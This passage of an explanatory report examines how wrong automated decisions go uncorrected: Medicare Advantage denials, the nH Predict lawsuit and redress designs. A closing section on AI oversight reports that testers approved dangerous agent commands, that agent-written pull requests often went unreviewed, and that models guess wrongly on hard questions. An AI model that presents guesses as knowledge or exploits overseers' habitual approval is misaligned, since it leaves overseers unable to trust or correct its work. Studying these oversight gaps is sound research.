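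The office estimated that 13.3% of the denials (95% confidence interval: 8.9% to 19.3%) were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules. Insurers had reversed about a fifth of these wrong denials, or 2.8% of all denials, within three months. In the sample, they had reversed every wrong denial that somebody appealed.

These results allow a rough estimate of the error rate among denials that nobody appealed. Wrong denials that still stood made up 13.3% − 2.8% = 10.5% of all denials, and nearly all of them must have been unappealed. Across Medicare Advantage in 2019, patients and doctors left 92.5% of denials unappealed, so about 10.5 ÷ 92.5 = 11% of unappealed denials were wrong. Insurers overturned more than 80% of the denials that were appealed, so the patients who appealed, or their doctors, seem to have been good at identifying wrong decisions.

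At the sample's rate, insurers would have wrongly refused about 545,000 of the 4.1 million requests they denied in 2024, with a range of roughly 365,000 to 790,000. Applying the 80.7% overturn rate to all denials would give 3.3 million. The lower estimate is still a large number of people, but it suggests that most denials followed the rules. In Michigan, however, re-reviews of unappealed fraud findings reversed about 70%, so the appeal rate alone doesn't show whether unappealed decisions are mostly right or mostly wrong.

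The 13.3% estimate measures how often denied requests met Medicare's rules, while an overturn rate measures how often insurers reversed their denials, perhaps after seeing new records. The estimate may be too low because three doctors had to agree that a denial was wrong, while one was enough to confirm it. But some of the denials it counts may have been permissible at the time, because insurers could add their own medical criteria if these were no stricter than Medicare's, and the guidance did not make clear what counted as stricter.

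Those extra criteria were a common cause of the wrong denials. One insurer refused a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome a walker, at an estimated cost of $112, because the patient had received a cane within the past five years. Medicare had no such limit, and the doctors found that the patient could not walk safely with only a cane. For coverage from 2024 onward, a federal rule requires insurers to follow traditional Medicare's criteria where these exist, so the error rate may have changed since 2019. The 2026 reports don't show whether it has, because they count denials and appeals without checking a random sample of files.

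The 2022 report also examined refusals to pay for care that patients had already received, and estimated that 18.1% of these were wrong. Some of the errors came from software. One insurer's system assigned the wrong tax number to a physical therapy provider, so the provider appeared to be outside the insurer's network. The insurer discovered the fault only when the inspector general asked for the file, and then said it might have affected 163 other claims. A single appeal would have recovered $108 and could have left the other claims uncorrected.

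### Does automatic review make insurers more careful?

Outside Medicare Advantage, a patient's failed appeal does not automatically go to independent medical review. This is true of Medicaid managed care, in which private insurers run the public programme for people on low incomes, and of the Marketplace plans that people buy for themselves under the Affordable Care Act. KFF compared the largest insurers in the three markets, using standard requests from 2025.

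| Market | Requests denied | Overturned on appeal | Automatic independent review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage | 12% | 67% | Yes |
| Medicaid managed care | 14% | 47% | No |
| Marketplace plans | 18% | 43% | No |

The 67% is not directly comparable with the 80.7% for 2024 because it leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, and because KFF weighted each insurer by its number of members instead of appeals.

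The inspector general has suggested that automatic review gives insurers a reason to look at an appeal more closely. Without it, an insurer can reject a good appeal and hope that the patient gives up, whereas under automatic review the case moves on even if the patient does nothing. Centene's figures fit this explanation. The company overturned more than 90% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage and 54% in Marketplace plans, so differences between companies cannot fully explain the gap.

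Other figures fit this explanation less well. UnitedHealth overturned 81% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, where no automatic review follows, while Kaiser Permanente overturned only 40% in Medicare Advantage, where review is automatic. Overturn rates also vary by type of treatment. Insurers overturned 95% of appealed denials for skilled nursing facilities but 36% for long-term care hospitals, though both come under the same review system. If Medicare Advantage members request more of the treatments for which insurers tend to overturn denials, their overturn rate would be higher with or without automatic review.

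The Medicare Advantage rate might also be higher because only people with strong cases appealed. Insurers did not have to publish the number of appeals, so this is hard to check. Under federal guidance, insurers should combine internal and external appeals in their counts, so the 67% may include denials that the independent reviewer reversed. Those reversals would be a benefit of automatic review, but they would not show that insurers had become more careful.

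The comparison therefore makes an effect plausible but does not show how large it is. A better test would introduce automatic review for some Medicaid plans and not others, then compare outcomes for the same kinds of request. Even if the effect were large, most patients would not benefit, because the independent reviewer sees a case only after someone has made the first appeal.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

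Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in spring 2022. UnitedHealthcare, UnitedHealth's insurance business, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of care until he died, according to Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, in *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*.

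Lokken's estate and other families sued UnitedHealth in federal court in Minnesota in November 2023, alleging that the company used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors' judgment. The program, developed by the UnitedHealth subsidiary naviHealth, compares a patient with a database of about six million others and estimates how many days of care the patient should need. Potter writes that internal documents set a target in 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and that staff who missed it risked discipline. If so, staff had little freedom to correct a prediction that did not suit a particular patient.

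The families also allege that only about 0.2% of patients appealed these denials, and that those who did won about 90% of the time. Many people have repeated the 90% figure as an "error rate". If both figures are right, appeals reversed 0.002 × 0.9 = 0.18% of the denials. If every patient had appealed, the share reversed could have been anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%, so the 90% figure is almost useless as an estimate of how often nH Predict was wrong. The low appeal rate supports a different complaint, that the company could rely on patients not to object.

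The inspector general's figures for June 2024 partly resemble the allegation. Insurers overturned 97% of naviHealth's skilled nursing denials that patients appealed. But across all insurers, patients appealed 18% of skilled nursing denials, which is 90 times the alleged rate. The figures and the allegation may measure different things, because the inspector general counted requests for admission, while Lokken disputed when coverage of his stay should end.

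UnitedHealth denies the allegations and calls it a "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions, according to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). UnitedHealth also gave evidence that naviHealth does not use the program for rehabilitation hospitals or long-term care hospitals, where it refused 68% and 73% of requests. naviHealth refused 14% of requests for skilled nursing facilities, where it does use nH Predict. The patients and costs differ, so the comparison does not rule out that the program increases refusals, but it shows that an insurer's contractor can refuse most requests without it. The order also cites a Senate investigation which found that UnitedHealthcare's refusals of post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. That timing fits the families' account, but the change of contractor could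 have raised refusals even without the software.

The trial may never establish whether nH Predict is accurate. The judge, John Tunheim, dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. He let the families argue that UnitedHealthcare broke its contract, which promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The main question is therefore who made them, much as the Newby judgment was based on the university's procedure and did not rule on the detector's score.

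In March 2026 the court ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the program's design, purpose and use, on how the company assessed and rewarded the staff who recommended care, and on its internal AI review board. The documents could show whether doctors were free to disagree with a prediction. But UnitedHealth does not have to disclose the source code, data, rules or medical guidelines behind the program, so the families cannot use this evidence to test the program's predictions.

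The families want compensation for premiums as well as for care. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members paid for a review by medical staff and got something worth less. On this argument, even people who never appealed would have a financial loss to claim. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed in September, replies that the plaintiffs lack standing and that their claims fail to the extent that they did not complete the appeals process. If the court accepted the second defence, people who found appealing too difficult could lose their claims. The company acknowledges that Lokken's representatives did appeal.

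As of early December 2026, the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the families until 31 December to ask the court to let them represent other members as a class. Under the same order, the case should be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken's fall.

### Appeals written by AI

Some services now use AI to draft appeals from a patient's denial letter and medical records. This should work best when the insurer's stated reason conflicts with a published rule. In the inspector general's sample, an insurer refused a hand MRI because the patient had not first had an X-ray, although Medicare did not require one. A program that can look up the rule could find this conflict in minutes. It can do less when the doctor's office has not sent a necessary record, although it could list what the patient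 needs to request.

Making appeal letters quicker to write would also change who appeals. Suppose the MRI is worth its estimated price of $365 to the patient, and writing an appeal takes ten hours, which the patient values at $20 each. With an 80% chance of success, the appeal gains $292 on average and costs $200, so it is worthwhile. With an 11% chance, roughly the error rate estimated above for unappealed denials, it gains only $40 on average, so it is not. If a program cut the work to one hour, the cost would fall to $20 and appealing would be worthwhile in both cases.

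Many more people with weak cases would then appeal, and the overturn rate would probably fall even if insurers judged each case as before. For the same reason, a service's success rate is poor evidence of how much it helps. Its customers might have won with a letter they wrote themselves, or might have chosen to appeal because their cases were strong. To measure the benefit, researchers would need to offer the service to a random half of patients with similar denials and compare how many in each half eventually got the treatment.

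More appeals would make denials less profitable. Medicare pays about $16,000 for an average stay in a skilled nursing facility. If an insurer denies 1,000 such stays, patients appeal 18% of the denials, and the insurer reverses 95% of those appealed, 829 denials stand. The insurer then avoids up to $13.3 million in costs, less whatever it spends on alternative care. If patients appealed 90% and the reversal rate stayed the same, only 145 denials would stand, and the insurer would avoid up to $2.3 million.

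An insurer could respond to AI-written appeals by denying fewer requests. Large insurers have promised faster approvals and fewer authorization requirements, but they did so under public and government pressure, so the promises are not evidence of how insurers respond to these appeals. An insurer could also use software to reject more appeals. In Medicare Advantage, each rejection would go to the independent reviewer and could lower the plan's star rating. In Medicaid managed care and Marketplace plans, the insurer could reject the appeal with little consequence to itself, and the patient would have to decide whether to continue.

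## Redress designs for errors that nobody appeals

A program that writes appeal letters helps only people who decide to appeal. In 2024, 88.5% of Medicare Advantage denials went unappealed, so even if such programs doubled the appeal rate, about 77% would still go unappealed. Some redress designs are meant to get more people to appeal. Others find errors, or make them less profitable, even when nobody complains.

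| Design | Barrier it removes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Clear notice | Not knowing about the decision or the reason for it | Better letters, and staff to answer replies |
| Help from an advocate | Lack of evidence, skill or confidence | Trained staff for every case |
| No loss during an appeal | Hardship while the dispute lasts | Payments to people who turn out to be ineligible |
| Random re-checking | Errors that nobody reports | Staff to check the sample and act on the result |
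| Correcting similar cases | Each person having to find the same flaw | Searching old records and repaying more people |
| Institution must prove its case | Missing evidence | Some genuine debts and frauds go unproved |
| Charges for reversals | The institution's gain from its own errors | Appeals that the institution fights harder |

### Making an appeal cheaper

A clear notice reaches people through a channel they use and tells them what the organisation decided, on what evidence, and how to object. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* recommends that government agencies plan for disputes when they first decide whether to automate, and test their designs with the people affected. HMRC sent out its 73-question form without such a test.

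Even a good notice does not supply evidence. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, analysed 168 legal cases and found that a challenge requires both access to the evidence and a law that makes the organisation liable for what the evidence shows. Someone who learns that their risk score was 0.73 cannot verify it or test alternatives. Stewart lists five ways that challenges fail and finds that most reforms address only one, opacity.

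An advocate can look for evidence and present it in terms that a reviewer will accept. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a system for detecting illegal holiday rentals and found that their ability to contest depended on the officials and third parties around them, much as it did for the housing applicants whom Karusala and colleagues met. In the Federal Trade Commission's study, about four in five consumers who found an error in their credit report got a correction with free expert help. None of these studies compared similar people with and without an advocate, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Each case also adds work for advocates. If each takes five hours, 100,000 denials would need 250 advocates working full time for a year.

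Under the third design, people keep their money until the dispute ends. The US Supreme Court set a similar rule for welfare in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), which requires an agency to offer a hearing before it stops someone's payments. Suppose HMRC doubts 100 child benefit claims for one child each, of which 60 are valid, and takes four weeks to settle them. If it pays everyone in the meantime, about £4,300 goes to ineligible people, some of which it may recover later. If it stops every payment, it withholds about £6,500 from eligible families.

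One drawback of continuing payments is that people may ignore the letter and miss the deadline. When HMRC stopped child benefit, the missing payment served as a warning. An agency that keeps paying needs another warning that is just as noticeable.

### Re-checking a random sample

Suppose that an agency has issued 100,000 denials that nobody appealed. An independent reviewer picks 400 at random, examines each one and finds 80 wrong. The estimated error rate is 80 ÷ 400 = 20%. If *p* is the share found wrong and *n* is the number checked, the usual 95% margin of error is

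1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

Here the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 400) = 0.039, or about 4 percentage points, so the agency has probably issued between 16,000 and 24,000 wrong denials. The margin barely depends on the total number of denials, so 400 checks would estimate the error rate among a million denials almost as precisely. Halving the margin would require 1,600 checks.

People in the sample can have errors corrected without a lawyer, a payslip or the courage to object. But the exercise corrects only 80 decisions and leaves about 19,900 wrong ones in place. To work as a remedy, it needs a mandatory second step, such as a rule that the agency must stop and re-examine the rest if the estimated error rate is above 5%.

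The sample can also reduce the work in that second step. Suppose that 100 of the 400 files relied on averaged income and 60 of those were wrong, while only 20 of the other 300 were. At those rates, the agency would have about 25,000 averaged cases containing 15,000 errors, and 75,000 others containing 5,000. It could find three-quarters of the errors with a quarter of the work by re-examining only the averaged cases. Among the Michigan cases that staff had handled, most reversals also came from averaged wages.

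A reviewer who sees only the agency's file will miss whatever the file lacks. HMRC's records showed that a family had booked a flight but not that they never boarded it. A small sample helps, because an agency that cannot telephone 100,000 people or look up their wage records can do so for 400. Reviewers also make mistakes. If they wrongly fault 5% of sound denials, they will report about 20 errors in a sample of 400 that has none, so a low measured error rate may reflect the reviewers' mistakes rather than the agency's.

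The inspector general's 2022 study of Medicare Advantage is good evidence that this method finds hidden errors, since nobody had appealed most of the wrong denials it found. The study could not show whether insurers would make fewer mistakes if they expected such a check every year.

### Correcting every similar case

An organisation that loses an appeal could be required to find out why, search its records for other people affected by the same error, and correct their cases too. One person's appeal would then help everyone the error had harmed. Without such a duty in Robodebt, the department corrected only the disputed debt each time it lost at the tribunal.

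The duty works best when the flaw lies in a method or rule, because the organisation can search for everyone it was applied to. *Contestability and law*, a set of lecture slides, describes a case in Arkansas in which people who received home care challenged a new method for allocating it. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court found that the agency had not given proper notice before adopting the method. A ruling like that concerns everyone whose care the method determines. But if an appeal succeeds because one patient found an old scan, there may be no similar case to search for.

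A duty to repay everyone affected would also change how organisations fight appeals. Suppose an agency has wrongly taken 600 from each of 10,000 people. An ordinary appeal puts 600 at stake for both sides. If one defeat obliged the agency to repay everyone, it would have 6 million at stake, while the person appealing would still have only 600. The agency would hire better lawyers or cancel the debt before a ruling, as Australia did with Madeleine Masterton's. The duty would therefore have to apply when an organisation gives in as well as when it loses, and the person appealing would need a lawyer whose costs do not depend on the size of their claim. Pooling claims, as the 555 subpostmasters did, evens out the stakes, but only for people who join.

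Correcting cases in bulk also benefits some people whose cases were decided correctly the first time. The law that quashed most Post Office convictions presumably cleared some subpostmasters who had stolen. Parliament accepted this because individual appeals would have left many innocent people waiting for years.

### Making the institution prove its case

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), by contributors from four German research institutions, argues that the operator of a system should have to show that a decision was fair and complied with the rules. *Contesting Black-Box AI Decisions* (Dignum, Michael and colleagues, 2025) turns this idea into a procedure. It distinguishes an explanation, which describes how a decision came about, from a justification, which shows that the decision was acceptable. A bank might explain that it refused a loan because of the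 applicant's age, but this would not justify the refusal under discrimination law.

Their procedure is a structured argument between the person and the institution:

1. The institution states its decision, for example that it should reject the loan.
2. The person can dispute it simply by asserting the opposite, which forces the institution to give a reason.
3. The person can attack that reason with a stronger argument or dispute the facts behind it.
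4. Whoever can no longer produce a strong enough argument loses.

The person does not have to prove anything at the second step of the procedure, so missing evidence initially counts against the institution. Dignum and colleagues have not tested the procedure on real disputes, and it starts only when somebody objects.

Putting the burden of proof on the organisation helps people who stay silent only if the organisation must meet it before acting. Before Robodebt, Australian officials had to obtain detailed pay records before they could claim a debt, even if the person never replied. Michigan's re-examination of unappealed fraud findings suggests how much the burden of proof can matter. Once missing wage records counted against the agency, it reversed about 70% of the findings.

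An agency that has to prove each debt must let some real ones go or spend more on finding evidence. This tradeoff is easier to accept when the agency is accusing someone than when someone is applying for payment, because an agency that had to prove every applicant ineligible would end up paying anyone whose circumstances it could not check. The proof also has to be more than a formality. American credit bureaus must delete entries that nobody can verify, but the company that supplied a wrong entry can verify it by consulting the same wrong record.

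### Charging for errors

An organisation that keeps the money from its mistakes has little reason to look for them. In Michigan, fraud penalties raised the agency's revenue from $3 million to $69 million, according to law professor Aziz Huq's Psyche essay *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*. Charging the organisation for each reversed decision would give it more reason to look for mistakes. In the laboratory experiment that preceded Europe's online dispute bodies, providers who paid only when they lost made more accurate decisions.

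The charge has to be large if few people appeal. Suppose a wrong denial saves an organisation 600 and everyone who appeals one wins. If a share *a* of the people affected appeal, a charge *F* makes wrong denials unprofitable only when

a(600 + F) > 600, so F > 600(1 − a) ÷ a

At Medicare Advantage's appeal rate of 11.5%, the charge would have to exceed about 4,600 for each reversal. At the 0.2% rate alleged in the nH Predict lawsuit, it would have to be almost 300,000. An organisation could avoid the charge by discouraging appeals or refusing to reverse its decisions.

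Random re-checking could avoid both problems. If a sample suggests that 20% of 100,000 denials are wrong, the government could charge the organisation for 20,000 errors, or for 16,000 to allow for the margin of error. The organisation would then gain nothing from a low appeal rate. No agency or insurer in the cases described so far has faced such a charge, so those cases don't show how an organisation would respond. It might improve its decisions or approve almost everyone, so regulators would need to sample approvals too.

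### Four kinds of right to contest

Legislators have mostly preferred to give individuals a right to object. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* summarises how the American law professors Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban sorted such rights along two dimensions. On the first, a contestation *rule* sets details in advance, such as notice, deadlines and the form of a complaint, while a contestation *standard* grants only a right to contest and leaves the details to whoever applies it later, including private companies. On the second, a *procedural* right covers only the process, while a *substantive* right also sets the grounds on which someone can win. The examples below fit these categories only approximately.

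| | Procedural | Substantive |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | American copyright law's counter notification, with fixed steps | American credit reporting law, with a deadline and a duty to delete unverifiable entries |
| Standard | The EU right to contest automated decisions | The EU "right to be forgotten", with grounds for removal but few procedural details |

With a rule, people know what to do and can detect delay more easily, but a fixed deadline can shut out someone who receives a letter late. A standard can adapt to different kinds of decision, though the organisation that made the decision may design the appeal. Substantive grounds give a reviewer something to check besides the score, such as whether an employer's weekly records support a fraud finding. All four kinds of appeal still depend on a person who objects. Kaminski and Urban also recommend human review, whose value is disputed.

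### Whether human review adds errors

Huq argues in Psyche that a right to human appeal can mean either a right to have one's own case decided correctly or a right to be judged by a well-designed system. He rejects the first for two main reasons. Research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954 suggests that adding human judgment to even a simple statistical tool tends to produce more mistakes. People with money and education are also more likely to appeal, whether or not the system got their case wrong.

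Huq imagines wealthy parents appealing low grades that their children deserved. If fallible reviewers raise some of those grades, the total number of errors goes up. He would therefore rely on compulsory audits or an ombudsman to check how often a system errs, who suffers from its errors, and whether a better design was available.

Whether appeals add errors depends on who appeals and how accurate the reviewers are. Suppose reviewers reverse 80% of the wrong decisions they see and 20% of the right ones.

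| Wrong decisions among 100 appeals | Errors corrected | New errors | Change in total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 18 | 10 more |
| 20 | 16 | 16 | None |
| 50 | 40 | 10 | 30 fewer |

With these reviewers, appeals help if more than a fifth of the appealed decisions are wrong. The share is lower than that for the parents Huq describes, but it would have been far higher for the claimants accused of fraud in Michigan. Huq notes that staff working with Michigan's software still got about 44% of fraud findings wrong, which he calls not much better than flipping a coin. That comparison is unfair to the staff, because if 5% of claims were fraudulent, 95% of accusations made by coin toss would be wrong.

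The Medicare Advantage figures for 2019 give his argument some support. Patients and doctors appealed about 7.5% of denials and won over 80% of the time, so insurers reversed at least 6% of all denials. But the inspector general estimated that only 2.8% of denials were both wrong under Medicare's rules and later reversed. Although the two figures come from different sets of cases, they suggest that many of the reversed denials had been defensible on the original file. Some of these reversals may have been mistakes, and others may have followed new documents from a doctor, which appeals are meant to allow. A table that counts all errors equally also gives an unnecessary scan the same weight as a missed one.

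A larger body of evidence concerns officials who review an algorithm's output before acting on it. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, 14 stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement without defining the term. Green compared these policies with research on how people use algorithms and concluded that people cannot reliably do what the policies require.

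Reviewers err both by accepting an algorithm's output and by overriding it. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they actually were. American judges often overrode advice to release defendants before trial, which led to more detention, and were often harsher towards Black defendants than white ones with the same risk score. The legal scholars Solove and Matsumi (2024) also conclude that people often perform badly when they review algorithmic output. However, in one study that Green cites, child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

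Most of this research tests whether people can spot a bad output, usually with much the same information as the algorithm. An appeal can bring new information, such as a pay record or a cancelled booking. Solove and Matsumi point out that automated decisions tend to leave out facts that are hard to quantify, and an appeal is one of the few chances to add them. The research therefore gives strong reason to doubt a second look at the same file, but weaker reason to doubt a hearing where the person produces a document. Green also objects that a right to request human review requires people to act after the harm has happened, which many lack the means or knowledge to do. That objection applies to both kinds of review.

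Green proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval. Both this and Huq's audits would protect people who never complain. Robodebt shows how both could fail, since officials ignored their own analysis of averaging and misled the Ombudsman who examined the scheme. An auditor, like a judge, therefore needs evidence that the organisation did not select.

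Human review may also make a bad system more acceptable. Yurrita Semperena found that explanations and appeal mechanisms made people see an automated process as fairer, and a later study found that human intervention had the same effect. Perceived fairness matters, but it doesn't measure accuracy, and someone who feels fairly treated may be less likely to appeal a wrong decision.

### The law in late 2026

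Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects. It allows exceptions, such as when a contract requires the decision or the person has agreed to it. In those cases the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the loop systems are no panacea for AI accountability* notes a lack of guidance on judging the quality of that human review.

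The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, reports in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the Council, which represents member governments, had dropped those changes from its draft by early 2026. The Council agreed its position on the package on 21 October. White, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, reports that final negotiations must wait for the European Parliament to agree its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

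Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of the part an AI system played in certain decisions. It covers "high-risk" systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and applies even if a person made the final decision. The right has probably applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, which SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains did not change. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that a July amendment postponed most duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, but Article 86 is outside the postponed chapter. Organisations could still argue that the right does not apply yet, because that chapter also contains the rules for deciding which systems count as high-risk.

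In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 relaxed the restrictions on fully automated decisions, except those that use sensitive data such as health records. Organisations must still tell people about significant decisions and let them seek human review. In the United States, the rules vary by state. Colorado's AI law, as first passed in 2024, included a right to correct data and appeal, but legislators postponed the law the following year. California finalised rules in 2025 that apply from January 2027 to businesses already using automated decision systems.

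| Law | Someone who complains | Someone who never complains |
|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Human review and a chance to contest | Limits on when a decision can be fully automated |
| EU, Article 86 | An explanation | Nothing |
| EU, duties for high-risk systems | Little directly | Testing and oversight intended to prevent errors, from December 2027 |
| UK, 2025 Act | Human review and a chance to contest | Information about the decision |
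| Colorado, as first passed | Correction of data and an appeal | Notice, and the company's own impact assessments |
| California, 2025 rules | An explanation, and a way to opt out or appeal to a person | Notice before the business uses the system |

None of these laws requires an organisation to re-check a random sample of unappealed decisions and correct the wrong ones. The EU has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, which could do the most for people who don't appeal.

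### England's 2020 exam grades

Wrong decisions can also be reversed without appeals if enough people notice them at the same time. When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its A-levels, the exams that largely determine university places. Teachers predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in every subject. The exam regulator, Ofqual, then calculated grades with a statistical model that relied heavily on each school's past results.

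Suppose a tenth of a school's students usually earned an A in a subject. In a class of 20, the model might give As only to the two students the teacher ranked highest. The student ranked third would miss an A however good their work was. The prediction might be reasonable for the class as a whole but arbitrary for that student, who never had a chance to sit the exam.

Students received their grades on 13 August, and nearly 40% of the grades were lower than their teachers had predicted. Students protested, and on 17 August the government abandoned the model's results and gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. Few individual appeals could have finished in those four days, and students who had not complained benefited as much as those who had. The blanket change also avoided the inequality that worried Huq, since nobody needed a determined parent to get a better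 grade.

The number of people affected cannot explain the speed, because Robodebt also harmed hundreds of thousands and lasted for years. Four other conditions probably mattered more. The students all received their results on the same morning, and they could compare them with a teacher's prediction. They had little reason to feel ashamed of a grade that a model had chosen, while people accused of cheating the benefits system often kept quiet. The government also had a replacement ready for every grade, at little immediate cost to itself.

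HMRC's child benefit checks met some of these conditions, and HMRC stopped the checks within weeks. Most of the other schemes met few of them. An agency that sends out accusations a few at a time can harm as many people without any of them seeing the pattern. It could make the pattern partly visible by publishing how many decisions it makes each week, how many people call about them, and how many it reverses. Outsiders would still need someone to explain the numbers.

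Public protest also corrected the grades crudely, since it could show that the model was unacceptable but not what grade any particular student deserved. Teachers had been generous on average, so top grades became much more common than in earlier years, and some universities had more qualified students than places. A student whose teacher had underestimated them gained nothing from the change.

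## Why people overseeing AI accept work they cannot check

Some people must approve what an AI produces before anyone uses it. For example, a programmer decides whether to let an *AI agent* (a program that carries out tasks with little supervision) run a command, and a manager decides whether to send out a report that an AI wrote.

People overseeing AI face some of the same burdens as someone disputing a debt. The AI produces work quickly, but finding a mistake in it takes time and skill, and work that nobody questions usually counts as correct. The condition for contesting a decision also applies to them, where *B* is the harm an objection would prevent.

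Overseers differ from people disputing automated decisions mainly in their authority. An overseer can usually reject an output without proving it wrong, and seldom risks a fine or a lawsuit by doing so. But the harm from a wrong output may fall on people who never see it and may have no right to object. Suppose a check costs a company 200 and has a 10% chance of preventing a flaw that would cost the company 500 and its customers 20,000. The check would save the company only 50 on average, so the company has reason to skip it, even though it would save the company and its customers a combined 2,050 on average.

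### Approving commands by habit

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask users for permission before it runs a command. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so the approval rate alone does not show that users are careless.

To find out whether people were reading the requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. One request in each session was for a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but only about 5% did when it came after 50 or more requests.

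An automated check blocked 937 of the same commands, so the danger was usually visible in the information available. The testers caught only six that the check missed, so letting either the person or the check stop a command would have stopped 943.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real user. Those who got through 50 requests may also have been the quickest to approve, which would explain part of the decline. Anthropic published the results when it made the automated check the default for most individual users and small teams, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval works badly. Even so, refusing took no more effort than approving, and most testers missed a command chosen to be obviously dangerous.

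Many users avoid the requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the permission checks switched off. Yet the same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before starting work. A plan describes the whole task, and users know what they wanted, so a bad plan is probably easier to recognise than a bad command. Some users may also have rejected a plan because they changed their minds, not because the plan was wrong.

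### Who reviews AI-written code

On GitHub, a website where programmers develop software together, a proposed change is called a *pull request*. A person in charge of the project can merge it into the software or reject it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) counted the recorded reviews of 33,596 pull requests that AI agents wrote for popular projects.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
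|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61% |
| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 23% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 4% |

As far as the records show, people helped review only 16% of the pull requests. The true share is probably higher, because a programmer can read a change and merge it without leaving a comment.

Projects have become more careful. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found that 34% of projects with agent-written pull requests merged all of them without review in May 2025, but only 13% did so in February 2026. Projects that skipped some reviews also seemed to choose which ones. They left 69% of agents' changes to tests unreviewed, but only 25% of agents' bug fixes. The unreviewed share of changes written by people ranged from 8% to 14%, so even agents' bug fixes got less recorded scrutiny.

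Reviewers who do look at agents' work often object. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a study in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than human ones, and another in which pull requests that programmers wrote with Claude Code fared worse than their other work. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations, which found that people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code than when reviewing human-written code.

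The default helps these reviewers because a pull request stays out of the software unless someone merges it. Among rejected pull requests from AI agents, one of the most common reasons for rejection was that the reviewer had abandoned them. A busy reviewer can therefore turn down work without finding a flaw in it, though this also discards good work.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites research showing that programmers later modify code written by AI agents less often than code written by people. When they do modify agents' code, it is more often to correct a fault than to adapt the code to a new need, while the reverse is true for human code. Programmers may change agents' code less often because it is sound or because fewer people have read it closely.

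### Guesses that look like knowledge

Overseers could check far less if an AI indicated when it did not know something. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models guess instead, using difficult factual questions on many subjects. Its *hallucination rate* is the percentage of wrong answers among all the questions a model did not answer correctly, including those it declined to answer. The rate was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, according to the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

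The 59% rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it is not the share of all its answers that were wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra answered more questions correctly than any model except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The scores in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) can be used to estimate how three other models would do on 100 questions.

| Model | Hallucination rate | Right | Wrong | No answer | Wrong share of answers given |
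|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |

Claude Opus 5.5 answers the most questions correctly, but a user would have to check about 83 answers to find the 17 wrong ones. A user of Gemini 4 Argon would have to look up 50 answers themselves, but could accept the other 50 unchecked and be wrong about only two. The questions are deliberately hard, so these error rates do not apply to everyday use.

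The differences between the models show that frequent guessing is avoidable. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% in GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% in GPT-6 Astra without losing accuracy. The rate rose again in GPT-6.2 Astra.

How developers score answers can encourage guessing. If a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, a guess can only help. If a wrong answer also costs a point, a guess with a chance *p* of being right earns

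p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

on average, so guessing pays only when *p* is above 50%. Artificial Analysis uses a score of the second kind for its overall ranking on this test, with no penalty for declining to answer.

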